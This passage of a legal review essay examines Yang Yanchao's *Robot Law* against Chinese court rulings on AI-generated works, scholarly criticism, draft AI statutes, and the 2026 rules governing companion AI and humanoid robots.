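No AI became the owner of anything in the three disputes that Yang cites. In the best known, the American researcher Stephen Thaler filed patent applications for two inventions attributed to an AI called DABUS. The inventions were a drinks container with a fractal outline, which artificial limbs and robot arms can grip easily, and a light that flashes in a pattern that attracts attention. Yang reports that Britain, the EU and the United States refused the applications, while South Africa accepted one on 28 July 2021 with DABUS as the inventor.

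Even in South Africa, Thaler owns the patent. The country's patent office did not examine whether inventions were new, so the grant is weak evidence that anyone had thought through whether an AI can be an inventor. Britain's Supreme Court confirmed the British refusal in December 2023. Chinese companies showed little interest in AI inventors either. The speech technology company iFlytek argued in comments to the World Intellectual Property Organization that an AI cannot exercise an inventor's rights, such as being named and paid, and that the rights should go to whoever operates it. Yang's human agent could collect the money, but that does not settle who should receive it.

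Yang presents the two Chinese cases as contradictory. In Tencent v. Yingxun, a Shenzhen court protected a stock market report written by Tencent's program Dreamwriter. Li Yu explains that the court considered both the text's form and how it was produced, and treated it as the company's work. The judges relied on choices Tencent's staff had made about data, templates and style. The copyright therefore went to Tencent as the program's user, a category missing from Yang's list of possible owners.

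In Feilin v. Baidu, a Beijing law firm sued after a user of a Baidu platform reposted its report on film industry litigation without the firm's name. According to teaching slides from Zhejiang Gongshang University, the firm wanted an apology and 10,000 yuan plus costs, and Baidu replied that statistical software had generated the report. The courts refused copyright in what the software had generated automatically, but they found that people had written the article itself and awarded the firm a small sum. Yang cites the appeal only as a ruling that works made by AI have no copyright. The two cases are closer than Yang suggests, because the judges in both looked for human choices.

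Later courts have done the same with pictures. In Li v. Liu, which Xi Lin (2025) discusses in *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China*, the Beijing Internet Court ruled on 27 November 2023 that Li held the copyright in a picture made with an AI model. Xinmin Weekly reported that Li had posted the picture on the social platform Xiaohongshu, and that Liu removed the watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article. According to Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径* ("Copyright in AI-Generated Content and Its Conflict with Knowledge Production"), the judges relied on Li's repeated changes to the instructions and settings, and a later case over a picture called 《伴心》 ("Companion Heart") followed the same approach.

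Li v. Liu fits Yang's idea of rewarding human imagination, although the judges subtracted nothing. It does not fit the prediction about property rights well, because the court also protected Li's personal right to be named and ordered an apology. In 2025, however, a court in Zhangjiagang refused copyright protection to a designer who had used AI to make pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair and could not produce adequate records of the creative process.

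Cao thinks the courts have gone too far in protecting AI output, which in Cao's view distorts the incentive to produce knowledge and shrinks the material that everyone can use. Cao would protect only a person's selection and arrangement of AI output, and would let others use even that under a licence set by statute. Wan and Li are also sceptical, arguing that the AI industry needs no extra encouragement from copyright. Neither position would allow an AI to own what it creates, and no Chinese court has needed to treat an AI as an owner.

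### Works and personal data as training material

Yang remarks that old works regain value as training data, which raises the question of who should receive that value. The 2022 paper rejects only the idea that the owners of the training material should own the output. Those owners could still be entitled to payment when a developer copies their work for training.

Lin Xiuqin (2021), in *人工智能时代著作权合理使用制度的重塑* ("Reshaping Fair Use in the Age of AI"), proposes treating AI training as fair use but letting copyright owners control any output substantially similar to their work. Lin thus wanted to expand fair use for machines, whereas Yang expected it to shrink for ordinary people. If both happened, companies could train AI on novels without permission, while readers could not copy from them. Ding Xiaodong (2024), in *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Copyright*, proposes a fairer exchange in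 which AI output belongs to the public if training counts as fair use.

Li An (2024), in *机器学习的版权规则* ("Copyright Rules for Machine Learning"), draws finer distinctions. Training a program that does not learn from the expression in works would create no obligation to copyright owners. Training one that learns how people in general write could count as fair use unless an owner had reserved the rights, and training one that imitates a particular author would require permission. The scheme is attractive, but a single language model can do all of these things, depending on what its user asks for.

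Payment is possible in some cases. Wang Nai and Gu Xinyu (2026), in *大模型“吃”了全网的语料* ("Large Models Have 'Eaten' the Whole Web's Text"), describe a reported plan by Apple to pay publishers whenever its assistant Siri uses their news. Counting uses is feasible when an assistant retrieves an identifiable article, but much harder when a poem draws on a million others, so Yang's objection about numbers still holds in such cases. In November 2026 the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 ("Wenhui Daily") still listed the legality of training on protected works without permission as an open question.

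The rule on personal data is clearer. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a document on AI disputes, which 中国青年报 (2026) ("China Youth Daily") reported. Under it, developers who train models on personal information that is already lawfully public generally do not infringe anyone's rights if they stay within reasonable limits and the person has not clearly refused. They need consent if the use would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests. Published judgments, the main material Yang's legal robots learn from, contain a lot of such information. Using them to learn how courts read contracts should be safe under this rule, but using them to rate how likely a particular person is to break a contract might well require that person's consent.

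## How the book was received, and what Chinese law has done since

No review, launch event, interview, prize or press notice for *Robot Law* has been found, although a search of the newspapers Guangming Daily and Legal Daily, or of the website Chinese Social Sciences Net, might still find one. The evidence so far doesn't show whether lawyers ignored the book, approved of it or argued about it somewhere less visible.

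The only citations of the book found so far are Yang's own, in the 2020 paper on AI in the courts. The closest thing to an independent judgement is Shi's response to Yang's "virtual personality", but it concerns the 2018 article rather than the book.

Jia Jian, who works on the philosophy of criminal law, argues that AI should become a legal subject, but the bibliography of Jia's *被害者視角* (2021) ("The Victim's Perspective") does not include *Robot Law*. Its roughly thirty entries do include Isaac Asimov's robot stories and an article on robot rights. One missing citation is weak evidence of how *Robot Law* was received, especially since Jia works in a different branch of law.

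### Liu Yanhong's criticism of the genre

In a 2019 article, Liu Yanhong attacks the kind of Chinese scholarship to which *Robot Law* belongs. Liu never mentions Yang or the book in the text or footnotes, so the criticisms are not a judgment of the book itself, though some would fit it much better than others.

Liu charges that scholars apply the label "AI" to machines that have no intelligence. They confuse automation, where a machine repeats a process, with autonomy, where it makes choices. One of Liu's examples is the robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, which was ordinary factory equipment. Another is theft from cash machines, which some legal scholars had begun to discuss as an AI problem, although China's first cash machine went into service in 1987. Liu remarks that, by this standard, a tractor that injures someone would also raise a question of AI law.

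FILE, the program in Yang's book that drafts lawyers' opinions, is more than a cash machine, but it would fail the stricter test that Liu borrows from the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy. That test requires an intelligent entity to communicate, know itself, know the outside world, pursue goals and create. Hardly any system in 2019 would have met the self-knowledge requirement. Whether FILE counts as AI also matters less than Liu suggests, because somebody has to check its opinions and answer for any mistakes either way.

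Liu also accuses scholars of inventing problems. Liu thinks lawyers had no reason to build theories of personality on Sophia's citizenship. Liu also dismisses copyright in machine-made works, arguing that a program that writes poems only combines words from a stored vocabulary and understands nothing of love or loneliness. But the copyright question turned out to be a real one, because within a few years Chinese judges had to decide who owned pictures made with AI. Liu's answer, that there is no copyright in such works, may still turn out to be right.

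Liu's discussion of AI in the courts comes closest to the known contents of Yang's book. Liu thought most of these systems were conveniences, such as speech recognition that saves a clerk from typing, and that their supporters had not yet explained why courts should use anything more ambitious. Yang himself admitted in 2020 that drafting judgments went poorly in homicide cases, which supports some of this caution.

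Liu and Yang agree, however, that the algorithm "black hole" is a real problem. Liu warned that developers could hide their own prejudices, or their company's financial interests, inside an opaque algorithm, and that people harmed by it would find it harder to get redress. Yang makes much the same complaint on page 446 of *Robot Law*.

Finally, Liu criticizes scholars for offering policy proposals in place of legal doctrine, the connected body of principles that keeps a change in one rule from upsetting the others. The main example is legal personality for AI, which raises the questions of whether an AI could sue a developer who took credit for its work, whether the developer would need the AI's consent before changing its program, and whether anybody could still own it.

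These questions are hard to answer if AI is a fictional legal subject, the view Yang favoured in 2022 and may have taken in the book. The AI's human agent could bring the lawsuit, but that does not settle whether an owner may rewrite or delete a legal subject. Comparing the AI to a company gives a partial answer, since nobody regards winding up a company as killing it, but Yang would have to explain how far the comparison goes.

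Liu objects most strongly to the idea of punishing robots. Liu points out that electronics repair shops delete data and alter programs every day, and that calling this punishment adds nothing because a robot feels no pain. None of the passages that Yang cites from *Robot Law* is about criminal law, so this objection probably doesn't apply to the book.

This criticism applies directly to Jia, who opens with the television series *Westworld*, in which robots take revenge on the people who abuse them, and proposes two stages of legislation. In the first, the state would introduce a regulation against damaging or interfering with intelligent robots, backed by new criminal offences that protect public order. In the second, once robots could register as legal subjects, the law would treat dismantling one as comparable to cruelly killing a person. Offenders might have to apologise to the robot,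 and robots might eventually gain the freedom to marry or vote. The passages Yang cites from the book are much more modest, and so is the 2022 paper.

The usual reply to Liu is that legal preparation should start early. Shi wanted scholars to develop the theory of AI personhood in advance, so that legislators could use it if they ever needed it, and Yang urged much the same in 2022.

Liu had already answered this argument, asking whether lawyers should also be drafting rules for extraterrestrials if early preparation never does any harm. Liu argues that nobody knows when strong AI will arrive, and that a statute written for it would go unused until then. Liu adds that machines smarter than people, with wills of their own, would have no reason to accept rules that today's lawyers had drafted for them.

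This is a strong argument against passing statutes early. It is a weaker one against early research, because research takes fewer resources and legislators tend to have little time for theory once something has gone wrong. Liu also assumes that AI will be either weak enough for existing law to handle or too strong for any human law to control. But a chatbot with no will of its own can still make a lonely person dependent on it, and by 2026 China had special rules on such dependence.

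### Two drafts by scholars

In August 2023 a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a complete AI statute. DigiChina published it in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Yang works at the same academy, but there is no evidence that Yang took part or that the group used *Robot Law*.

The group's draft gives AI no legal status. It requires that people always be able to supervise and control AI, and it makes the individuals and organisations that develop, provide or use AI each responsible for their own activities. If an AI harms someone's personal rights, a developer or provider that has neglected its duties must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Developers and providers would need a permit for AI on a "negative list" of sensitive products, and only a legal person established in China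 could get one.

The group also addressed the "black hole" problem. Users could demand an explanation of any AI decision that greatly affected their rights and interests, and complain if the explanation was unreasonable. Yang's 2020 proposal that courts publish their code was more radical, but a plain explanation is probably more useful to most litigants. Providers would also have to audit their data and algorithms at least every two years. Because they would arrange these audits themselves, an outside examiner of the kind Yang wanted would still be useful.

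A second group published its own draft on 16 March 2024. The text, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, is the work of six university academics and an engineer at a research academy for information technology. (This Yang is Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law.)

Their rule on ownership is the clearest contrast with Yang Yanchao's fictional subject. Only a natural person, a legal person or another legal entity could own the copyright or a patent in content generated with AI. An AI could fall into the last category only if some other statute had already made it an entity. The provider and the user could agree on who owns the output, and without a clear agreement the rights would go to the user. If a program's poem earned 10,000 yuan, the person who prompted it would normally get the money, provided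 that the poem qualified for copyright.

Whether it qualified would depend on how much the user had contributed to the final result. Yang's algorithm deduction addresses the same question, but Zhang and colleagues propose no subtraction or percentage. They also don't say how much contribution is enough, so judges would face the same difficulty that Yang left unresolved.

The drafters put all liability for accidents on people and companies. A provider pays if it has neglected its obligations, a user pays if the user is at fault, and the ordinary rules on defective products still apply. For "critical" AI, which includes systems with a significant effect on people's lives, the provider has to prove it was not at fault. Injured people could claim directly from an insurer, and whoever was liable would have to make up any shortfall. If the pedestrian had losses of one million yuan and the insurance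 covered 600,000, the liable company or user would owe the other 400,000. Under Shi's scheme for robot personhood, the pedestrian might have had to bear part of that amount. The pedestrian could still lose the uninsured part under the draft if nobody was at fault and the car had no defect.

The drafters also allowed for legal limits on compensation, except where the developer or provider of critical AI had acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The law can set such limits without making robots legal persons.

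In 2020, Yang had proposed that machines take over most of the work of applying the law, but the 2024 draft would allow AI output only as a reference in judicial work. Even for general AI, meaning AI with broad cognitive abilities, humans would remain responsible under the draft. Developers would have to make it safe and report their safety assessments to the authorities.

Neither draft is law. Introducing a 2024 forum, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"), the journal's editors reported that drafts like these had made support for AI legislation the mainstream view among academics, although its aims, structure and detailed rules remained in dispute. Most of the contributors had helped write the 2024 draft, so the forum was not neutral.

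### Companions and humanoid robots

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued China's first binding rules close to the book's subject, relations between humans and robots. The rules, which cover human-like AI services, took effect on 15 July. According to Roeingh's *Love, Simulated* (2026), they apply to services that simulate a person's character and way of talking to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. They do not apply to customer service bots or study aids.

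The market was worth about 50 billion yuan in 2025, and in a survey of more than 8,500 minors, over a fifth showed signs of dependence on AI. Providers may not pander to users to the point of dependence, or manipulate their emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions. They may not offer minors virtual partners. They must show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and must not obstruct a user who wants to leave. If a user is in immediate danger of suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

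All of these duties fall on providers, except that app stores have a checking role. The AI itself has no legal status. In July, for example, Alibaba immediately closed the companion service in its Qianwen app, and ByteDance gave users of Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, three months to move their data to another app before deletion. Roeingh describes users mourning characters they had talked to for years. Neither company needed the characters' consent, which answers one of Liu's questions for current practice.

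The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan even when someone is harmed, so the threat of suspension probably mattered more to companies of this size. Enforcement also has gaps. Providers have had to decide for themselves what counts as "sustained emotional interaction", and minors can get around age checks by using someone else's identity card.

Jia sees people's attachment to robots as an ethical reason for the criminal law to protect robots, while the regulators see it as a danger from which the law should protect people. The regulators have the better case at present, because there is survey evidence of the dependence, while the robots' interests remain speculative. Nothing Yang cites from *Robot Law* concerns attachment of this kind.

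Regulators are now extending the same approach to physical robots. On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced plans for a compulsory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots, as Zhou Yuan and Zhang Zhongren (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* ("China Plans a Standard for the Ethical Design of Humanoid Robots"). A robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot and get a user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, and users would be able to turn off its emotional mode with a single button.

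Each machine would also carry a unique code that nobody can alter. Supporters of robot personhood have also wanted robots to be registered, but the purpose here is presumably to trace responsibility to a company. The plan is open for comment only from 3 to 9 December, and the standard has not yet been written.

### A general AI law

China had no general AI statute at the start of 2026. Cao Yin (2026), in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, quotes Zhang Yi, a member of the country's top political advisory body, who complained that existing rules were scattered and that the law still had gaps on driverless-car accidents. A revised Cybersecurity Law had taken effect on 1 January, with provisions on AI research, ethics and risk monitoring. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told Cao that trying to write perfect rules early in a technology's development was unrealistic and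 might stifle it.

Scholars disagree about when to enact a unified AI statute. In *人工智能立法的基本问题* (2025) ("The Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence Law"), Mei Xiaying argues that the time has not fully come, partly because the law can respond to technology only slowly and to a limited extent. Mei would eventually base such a statute on two ideas, deep learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines. The second is also the subject of *Robot Law*, though this overlap does not show that the book influenced Mei.

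Sun Xiaoxia (2026) writes in *中國人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation in China") that by June 2026 the government had committed to moving ahead with drafting AI legislation. Chen Lu (2026) reported for the Beijing News that in November a justice ministry official, Yang Xiangbin, was still calling for progress on AI-related legislation.

Sun's own proposal allows for something close to Yang Yanchao's fictional subject. Sun distinguishes what an AI can do from how well it understands and judges, and notes that legal responsibility has traditionally depended more on the second. A system that performs very well but understands little should therefore not be held responsible, and in most cases the developer, deployer or user should be. If highly autonomous systems arrive, Sun would consider a limited personification, only to assign liability and spread risk.

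Sun insists that this would not make the AI a legal subject, but the difference is hard to see in practice. If an injured person could sue the AI by name and collect from a fund held in its name, the AI would be a legal subject in the minimal sense Yang had in mind in 2022.
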